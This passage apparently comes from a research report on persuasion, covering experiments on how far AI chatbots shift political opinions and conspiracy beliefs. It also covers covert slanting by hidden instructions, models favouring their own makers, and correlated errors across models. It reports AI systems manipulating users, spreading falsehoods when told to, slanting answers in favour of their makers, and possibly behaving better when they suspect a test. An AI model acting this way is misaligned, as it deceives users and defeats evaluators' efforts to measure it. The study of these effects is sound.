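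The table's similar figures for how well half a minute of advertising and a news channel persuade people are hard to compare, because the advertising was tested in a laboratory. People there watch the advertisement, hear no reply from the other side and say soon afterwards how they would vote. In an election they may ignore it, see the opponent's advertisement next and have weeks to forget both.

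Field experiments in real campaigns find much smaller effects. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 experiments on contact with voters in American general elections, mostly by canvassers, telephone or post. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Some early contact changed minds when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the change had faded by election day. These experiments provide less evidence about television advertising, and their messages could not adapt to each voter's objections, as AI systems can.

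The canvassing result does not contradict this, because the New Haven canvassers were trying to get people to vote, not to change whom they voted for. Campaigns can win votes by finding supporters who might stay at home, and a brief reminder may be enough to get them to vote.

Repetition matters because the effect of each message fades. If one message moves opinion by 1 point and half of the effect disappears each week, only 0.06 points remain after four weeks. Repeating the message every week would eventually keep opinion about 2 points from where it started, measured just after each message. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the people who are easiest to persuade change their minds first.

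The influences backed by good evidence all lasted for weeks or years. Fox News and X's algorithm also took little effort to receive, since Fox came with viewers' cable packages and 76 per cent of the X users were already on the algorithmic feed, which is the default. The judges' course was demanding, with classes that sometimes ran from nine in the morning until ten at night, but it had their attention for at least two weeks. Trust probably helps too, but the evidence is weaker because none of these experiments varied trust alone. Slant is not necessarily what persuades. According to Martin and Yurukoglu, newspapers in the free-newspaper experiment raised the Democratic vote whatever their politics.

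Someone with money to spend on opinion would therefore do better to own a channel, or control what people see by default, than to buy advertisements. This favours owners over ordinary donors and helps explain why a challenger's cheaper messages may not close the gap. The studies support the claim that position gives some speakers an advantage. They don't test Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that the advantage reinforces itself, because none of them followed the owners to see whether influence brought them more wealth and then more influence.

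## How far AI systems change what people believe

Unlike a leaflet or a television channel, an AI system can answer a voter's objections. Researchers have run many experiments to see how much difference this makes, and most follow the same plan. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with an AI instructed to argue for one side, and then rate it again. A comparison group has no such conversation, or chats about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of 10 points could come from many people moving a little without changing sides, so it does not mean that the AI won over 10 per cent of people.

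### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how far 19 AI models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. On average across the versions they tested, the AI moved people 9.4 points towards its side, and people who had started out opposed moved 15.2 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent further than a 200-word message that the same model had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

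Much of the public worry concerns ever larger models and arguments tailored to each listener. Hackenburg and colleagues found that other things mattered more:

| What changed | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The model received information about the person | 0.4 |
| The model's initial training used ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| The model had instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
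| A second model picked the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o replaced an older one of similar size | 3.5 |

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to behave as an assistant, which is called post-training. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues also did their own post-training, using 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's beliefs. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most. With this method, the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Groups that could never afford to build a leading model can therefore still use persuasive AI.

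Of the instructions tested, telling the AI to offer facts and evidence made it most persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, and found 81 per cent accurate. But when they instructed the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

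They also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings. The last two rows of this table follow from the two above them.

| | Average version | Most persuasive version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims per conversation | 4.7 | 15.5 |
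| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

A person talking to the most persuasive version would hear about three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones. Roughly a third of the additional claims would be wrong.

The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims, not what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, though this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the versions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. David Rand, a senior author of the study, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a bot short of accurate evidence starts "grasping at straws". If he is right, a ban on making things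 up would hinder persuaders most when few true facts support their case.

### Conversations with voters

Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin, Rand and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (reviewed in Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters just over 2 points towards him (Smithsonian Magazine, *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*).

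Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved voters by about 10 points, as did one with 500 people on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans probably had firmer views of Trump and Harris than of psychedelics, so their views of the candidates were harder to change. About a third of the effect lasted a month.

Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The comparison makes the chatbots look somewhat more persuasive than they are, because a rating on a scale is easier to change than a vote, and the participants had agreed to listen.

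Although the chatbots had instructions to stick to the facts, those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country and with every model studied. Vargiu and Nai suspect that the models have less information that helps the right. The candidates may also have differed in how much accurate evidence there was to cite.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether chatbots are more persuasive than skilled people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. Three of the experiments covered ten British policy questions. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

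| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional fundraisers | The issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
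| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues. None of them individually did better than the AI.

The AI's advantage came from speed. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. The experiment also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which a real campaign would allow.

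A fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

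Opinions also drifted back. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 people from the policy experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The fading seems to slow down, leaving a small lasting change, because practically nothing would be left after ten months if opinions kept losing 60 per cent of their shift every month, as they did in the first month of the 2025 experiments.

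### Who would gain

Hackenburg and colleagues expect that persuasive AI could strengthen people who are already powerful. Large companies, campaigns and governments can most easily access the best systems, and could use them in place of the professionals they now hire. Even if both sides of a dispute had the same system, the company supplying it could choose which positions the system would argue.

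They also think that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners. Citizens could also be better informed if AI systems' claims are more accurate than the advocacy they replace. In these experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

The experiments give little evidence about which tendency would win, because the researchers supplied the audience, and money and ownership help most in finding one.

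### Selling books

People do go to AI for commercial advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

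| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide what it was doing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

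The score is the share of the books a shopper named as promoted that were actually promoted, and shoppers who noticed no promotion score zero. The warning and labels doubled the score but hardly changed what people chose. The difference of 5.7 percentage points in their choices could be due to chance.

The shoppers had little to lose because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so a promoted book was on average as good as any other. Once they learned which books the chatbot had promoted, only about 5 per cent fewer of all participants in the persuasion groups preferred their book to a dollar in cash. A sponsor with a bad product might persuade fewer people, and people choosing a government have stronger views than people choosing a novel. But many public questions are like the choice of a novel, because most people have never thought about them and would accept a plausible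 suggestion.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

If true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, making persuasion easier should on balance help the truth. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported the most encouraging evidence for this. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and then had an AI answer those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments, very large effects for a single conversation. Later effects have been smaller but still substantial, averaging 0.45 standard deviations in a review of nine trials cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026).

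Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then tried to find out why it works by removing possible causes one at a time. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI was trying to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or arguments.

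This seems to conflict with the finding that conversation beats a written message. But each message about a conspiracy theory answered the reader's own stated reasons, whereas the political messages were the same for everyone. Conversation may help mainly by bringing out the facts that matter to a particular person. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring nor interaction clearly improved on a generic message.

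The conspiracy experiments count against the strongest form of the argument that people mainly want justifications for what they already believe. Someone who wanted only a justification would have no reason to give up the belief on hearing good evidence. Williams could answer that the participants were paid to have the conversation and would never have sought it out. He could add that they may have dropped a belief while keeping the loyalties behind it, as partisans did when fact-checkers corrected them.

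The method may also work on conspiracy theories that are still developing. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) applied it to theories about current events, where there are usually fewer established facts to cite.

### Arguing people into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly chose whether an AI argued for it or against it. A fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false. The table shows how many points belief moved on a scale of 0 to 100.

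| AI model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Unless it had to be accurate, the model was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o. But when the researchers told GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a model that resists such instructions, but in early 2026 the other leading models did not resist them.

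The instruction to be accurate worked partly because the model often could not both follow it and argue for a theory. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was told to support a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory. In the rest, it still raised belief by selecting true facts that misleadingly supported the theory and leaving out context. Tobacco companies used the same tactic when they publicised genuine studies that suited them. The tactic is hard to police because a fact-checker who examines each claim separately will find nothing wrong.

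Arguing for the truth had some advantages. When the AI argued against a theory, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when the AI with no safeguards argued in favour. In the last of the four studies, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI had argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, which might be due to chance. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately think is likely, as Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius assume. The posts were hypothetical, though, and people may be less careful with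 a real account.

### Whether people notice a bad adviser

Listeners could protect themselves by learning which advisers to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people thirty tricky questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and had them discuss five with an AI. In the early conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

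When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable AI 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent. Arguing for the truth made the AI more persuasive only when the participant was already very confident. The researchers chose questions that people tended to get wrong, so participants had little knowledge to help them resist persuasion. But voters have similarly little knowledge of many policy questions, and they seldom learn the right answer afterwards.

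Listeners in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did no better at judging honesty. Whether they thought the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what he said was inaccurate.

### Hearing both sides

In nearly all these experiments the listener hears one advocate, whereas the case for open debate rests on hearing several. Few researchers have tested this with AI. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether controversial claims were true after questioning either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or a single copy that argued for an assigned side. The debate helped people assess the claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges corrected their mistakes after a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, but weaker AI models in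 the same role did not. People may therefore lose some of the benefit of debate if they leave the weighing of arguments to an AI system.

The conspiracy experiments include something close to a debate. After the AI without safeguards had raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and another AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 below where it had started. This is good evidence that people can recover from a false argument, but the test favored the rebuttal because the researchers told participants which side had misled them.

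Debate experiments are also designed to meet most of the conditions in Milgrom and Roberts's model. Both sides are heard, they have equal time and ability, and the judge wants the right answer. No one has tested how people fare when one side has much more to say. In the speed experiment, the unrestricted AI moved people 4.2 points further than the one held to human pace, which gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If opposing arguments simply cancel out, which is only an assumption, someone who heard both sides would end up about 4 points nearer the faster side, even if the slower side was right.

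### What happens in ordinary use

Most of these experiments paid participants for their attention. Velez and colleagues tested what an AI company could achieve by quietly instructing its chatbot to take sides. They built their own chatbot, with web search and other standard features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants had four weeks to get used to it, then spent eight weeks in one of three randomly assigned groups.

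For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, when the subject came up naturally, at most once per session. A second group used an ordinary chatbot throughout. The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a hypothetical ballot on a basic income of $1,500 a month, covert argument would have shifted about 1 per cent of votes and the open conversation 21 per cent. The 1 per cent estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

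The covert conversations had roughly a tenth of the open conversation's effect, and lack of reach explains only part of the gap. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, although the researchers had added a news story and suggested topics to encourage it. Among people the argument reached, they estimate an effect of about 0.068, which is twice the average for the whole group but only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Lack of reach therefore halved the effect, and the remaining factor of five came from how little argument there was and how long ago people had read it. The passages that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

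People whose habits gave the chatbot the most chances to argue received more than twice as many of its brief arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. Long exposure to television channels and feeds has changed people's opinions, but two or three passing remarks over eight weeks may be too little to count as that.

Before the main experiment on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to be favourable for a random half of them. Opinion of social media rose by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. The hidden slant worked because people were already discussing the subject and paying attention to it.

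In ordinary use, people seldom discuss elections with AI systems. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, just before the US midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in 0.51 per cent of American conversations with its Claude models, and requests for advice on how to vote in 0.01 per cent. At 0.51 per cent, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections about once every twenty weeks. But a few politically engaged people probably account for most such conversations, and their opinions are the hardest to change.

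People whose chatbot covertly took sides were also more likely to think it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, around a tenth of a standard deviation, but the chatbot had argued with great restraint. A company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully would probably persuade more users but also put off more of them.

How far an AI shifts average opinion depends on how many people it reaches. If 5 per cent of voters have a long conversation with an AI that moves them 13 points, the average shift across all voters is 0.65 points at first. If the effect then fades as it did in the 2026 follow-up, the average shift after ten months is about 0.1 points.

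Covert persuasion has a weaker effect on each person, but a popular chatbot can reach far more people. If a chatbot used by 20 million voters shifted 1 per cent of their votes, it would change 200,000 votes, as many as DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated Fox News had gained for the Republicans in 2000. A 1 per cent shift is a generous reading of the experiment, because people were paid to use the chatbot and the researchers picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views. But the researchers only added an instruction to an existing model, and a company could train its model to persuade.

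## Who decides what AI systems say, and whether rival systems are a check

An AI company can already make its chatbot take sides, because it controls most of what shapes the chatbot's answers. In the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after discussing it with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who discussed it with a human persuader. If a company used that persuasive ability to serve its own interests, the damage would depend partly on how easily users could find a different answer elsewhere.

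### Where a developer can tilt an answer

Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, and the model can pick up any slant in that text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) uses a collection of 118 million articles from government-controlled news outlets to measure how much of this web text comes from such outlets. The share is substantial in several languages with little text online, reaching 17.8 per cent for Uyghur. A model could therefore learn a government's view of events even if nobody at the AI company wanted it to.

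Developers can also remove text from a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, filtered out Russian state propaganda using blacklists of websites and extra checks on certain topics. The paper argues that Russian law suppresses some opinions, for instance about gay rights, so the Russian-language web over-represents the state's view. Such censorship distorts what a model learns in much the same way as the tobacco industry's selection of studies misled policymakers. But filtering lets the developer decide what counts as propaganda, and users of the model cannot see what was removed.

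After this initial training, companies train the model further to give answers that human raters prefer and that fit the company's written rules. Raters who share an outlook can pass it on to the model even if it isn't in the rules, just as raters who like agreement can produce a model that flatters its users.

Companies also give a model instructions, normally hidden from users, before each conversation. These are much easier to change than training, and a change can affect every user at once. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that xAI's head of engineering acknowledged in 2025 that someone had altered the instructions of the company's chatbot, Grok. The change excluded sources saying that Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's founder, spread misinformation.

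When a system searches before it answers, its choice of sources can also tilt the answer. One blog post that Finke and Casper collected reported that Grok had consulted Musk's posts on X before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Sources can tilt an answer without any false statement. Russia's English-language state media cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. A system that drew on both for news of a third country would probably find more Russian articles than Ukrainian ones.

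### Whether AI systems play down their makers' controversies

Finke and Casper tested whether AI systems protect the companies that make them. They collected 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of seven AI companies, mostly from the *New York Times* and the technology link-sharing site Hacker News. They asked 21 models, three from each company, 25 different questions about the stories, such as whether the story was a reason to boycott the company or whether its author was fair. Other AI models, which were not told who had made the model they were judging, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourably it treated the company.

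The raw scores would mislead, because some models respond more favorably to every company and some stories are more damaging than others. Suppose a company's models average 3.0 on stories about their own maker and 2.6 on stories about its rivals, while other companies' models average 2.4 and 2.6 on the same stories. The first company's models score 0.4 points higher on stories about their maker than on stories about its rivals, and the other companies' models score 0.2 points lower, so the tilt is 0.6 points. Finke and Casper's statistical model makes this kind of comparison and also allows for differences between questions and between judges. They published their method before running the test.

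They express the tilt on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a company's models were as favorable as possible to their maker and as unfavorable as possible to everyone else. The right-hand column gives the tilt in points on the judges' scale.

| Company | Tilt towards itself | Points on the 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.2 |
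| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.1 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | 0 |
| Meta | −0.003 | 0 |
| Google | −0.011 | 0 |

The figures for Alibaba, Meta and Google are too small to distinguish from zero. The other four are very unlikely to be due to chance.

A user would struggle to notice even the largest of these tilts. When Finke and Casper showed Grok the blog post about Musk's posts and asked how to change their dealings with xAI, it replied "No changes needed" and praised the company's transparency. Anthropic's Claude, shown a complaint about a billing problem that had lasted more than a month, advised keeping the subscription. Finke and Casper picked these examples because they were unusually favourable, but a reasonable person might have given the same advice. By a rough calculation from the study's margins of error, reliably detecting xAI's tilt would take a few dozen answers about xAI and as many about its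 rivals. Detecting OpenAI's would take several hundred of each.

The scores measure favourability, so they do not show which models are right. A company's models might be more favourable because they have more information about the context, or the rivals' models might be too negative. Finke and Casper also had few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The newest models showed the least tilt at all four companies. DeepSeek's fell from 0.133 in an earlier model to 0.048 in the latest. This may be real improvement, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. At least 23 answers from two Claude models mentioned that someone might be testing them. Answers from Anthropic's models also questioned whether the story was genuine 22 per cent of the time when they were about Anthropic, compared with 9 per cent when they were about other companies.

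### Why a system might favour its maker

Finke and Casper consider three explanations, but their experiment cannot tell them apart. A company may deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, or it may do so by accident, for example by training them on documents written by employees who like the company. A third possibility is that a model that can identify its maker may come to protect that company without anyone having trained it to.

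The companies' published rules could make a model either less or more likely to favour its maker. OpenAI forbids its assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis. Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on political topics, but also to be cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation through its own actions. A model could easily extend that caution to what it says about bad news for Anthropic. However, Claude models were the only ones that sometimes told users which company had made them and advised users to take that into account.

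Users get the same slanted answer whether or not anyone intended the slant, though intention matters for deciding whom to blame. The result for Alibaba, Meta and Google suggests that a company can avoid a measurable tilt, whether or not it tries to.

### How many people get news from AI

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that an average of 10 per cent of people across its markets get news from an AI chatbot in a given week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Among people under 35, the figure is 16 per cent. Only 1 per cent call chatbots their main source of news, according to the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Use is concentrated among people who already follow the news closely, so most chatbot users would hear of a major story elsewhere.

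The Reuters Institute found no increase in the use of chatbots for news in the United States, but *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), published six months later, reports a rise since 2025. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that before the midterm elections, 8 per cent of American adults were using chatbots for information about them, mostly about candidates or issues. The tiny share of conversations with Claude that concern elections would suggest far fewer users, but a person needs to ask only once to count as one.

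Many more people use AI for information that they may not think of as news. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) found that 38 per cent of respondents had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 11 per cent in 2024, and that 57 per cent had seen an AI-generated answer in a search engine. Search summaries therefore reach more people than chatbots, including people who never chose to consult an AI. Finke and Casper found no tilt in Google's models, but they did not test its search summaries.

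Chatbot use is fairly concentrated. In the six countries that Simon and his colleagues have surveyed every year since 2024, 51 per cent of people use some AI system each week and 34 per cent use ChatGPT, according to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a set of research notes on the survey. About two thirds of weekly users therefore use ChatGPT, roughly the same proportion as in 2025, when the figures were 34 and 22 per cent. The market has grown by half without becoming less concentrated. But weekly users now use about two systems each on average, which gives many of them easy access to a second opinion.

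### What users notice

Competition can punish a slanted system only if users notice the slant or hear about it. Some participants in Velez and colleagues' study seem to have noticed the chatbot's covert arguments, but the slants Finke and Casper describe are subtler and concern companies about which most users have no strong opinion.

Political slant is easier to suspect. Finke and Casper cite research finding that the political views models express partly match those of their creators, and users who disagreed with those views might be expected to leave. So far, neither the left nor the right seems to have done so. The Reuters Institute found that 16 per cent of very left-wing people and 15 per cent of very right-wing people use chatbots for news. This is only indirect evidence of how slanted they think the answers are, because people at both extremes are more interested in news than average,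 and each side may have moved to different chatbots.

Users do notice plain errors. Haner reports that 57 per cent of Americans who get news from chatbots think they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Yet people keep using chatbots, apparently because they are fast. Simon found that 64 per cent of users chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while only 21 per cent said it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

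Some users could check an answer by opening the articles behind it. Across 27 markets, 9 per cent of people use chatbots for news, and 4 per cent, a little under half of those users, say they always or often click through to the source. People tend to overstate good habits like this. A third of chatbot news users also ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, so a chatbot that gives slanted answers may steer them away from the newspapers that would have exposed the slant.

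### Five systems that make the same mistakes

A careful user might put the same question to five AI systems and trust an answer that all five gave. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the systems err independently, as it did with the five reporters who investigated the water company. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if two systems' errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always err together.

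Suppose N systems each estimate some quantity, are right on average, and have an average squared error of E. If their errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and the average of the N estimates has a squared error of E ÷ N. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, less cancels, and the squared error is:

E × (1 + (N−1)ρ) ÷ N

To find how many independent systems, n, would be equally accurate, set this equal to E ÷ n. The result is:

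n = N ÷ (1 + (N−1)ρ)

Five systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (5 ÷ 4.2). If each system's estimate of how much a tariff will raise prices is typically off by 2 percentage points, the average of five independent estimates would be off by about 0.9 points. With a correlation of 0.8, the average would be off by about 1.8 points, hardly better than asking one system.

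Adding more systems does not help much, because n, the number of independent systems a group is worth, cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. The table shows values of n.

| Correlation between errors | 2 systems | 5 systems | 20 systems | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

### How far models' errors agree

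Researchers have measured correlations of about 0.3 to 0.8 between the errors of different AI models, depending on the task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine leading models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, compared with 5.8 for human raters. A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more than the 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time. Many of the questions were ambiguous enough to divide the human raters too, so some of these errors are matters of judgement.

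Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models provided about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but this comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a surprising event makes even independent forecasters wrong in the same direction. Surprises cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the models shared many errors that people avoided. The combined forecast of people on the website the questions came from had about half the squared error of the best model.

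Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had begun to copy the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, and found none. The test was too weak to rule out a small effect, and these forecasters were better than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some of that agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark good models wrong when they agree on the right answer. Still,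 the result gives little reason to expect better models to be more independent.

Taking the majority answer from many systems can be worse than asking one good one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and their majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model was right, but a user who did not know the law could not have told which one.

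Choosing systems from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models on true and false claims, reading their verdicts from their internal activity. Pairs from different developers had a lower correlation than pairs from the same one, 0.26 against 0.36. But both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9 per cent of the time, against 9.8 per cent. If two models each accept a fraction p of false claims, the chance that both accept the same one is:

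p² + ρp(1−p)

Suppose two systems each accept one false claim in five. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Even with no correlation, both would accept 4 per cent, because each is wrong so often. A user may therefore gain more from a more accurate second system than from one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

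None of these tests covered contested political questions, and many of the models are now old. The results matter less for slants that differ from one company to another. Grok is unusually favorable to xAI, but its rivals' models are not, so a user who asks one of them about xAI can correct for Grok's slant. This is close to Milgrom and Roberts's case, in which the truth comes out because someone always has a reason to tell it. So rival systems are a better check on slants that serve one company's interests than on errors they all learned from the same web data.

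### Capture when each answer is private

The same question arises when a government wants to suppress a story. In Besley and Prat's model, it succeeds if V/N ≥ R, where V is the value of suppression, N is the number of outlets, and R is what one outlet would earn by publishing alone. N is small if it counts AI systems instead of newspapers. The government in the earlier example, with V at 100 and R at 15, could afford to silence six systems, and most people may not have heard of that many.

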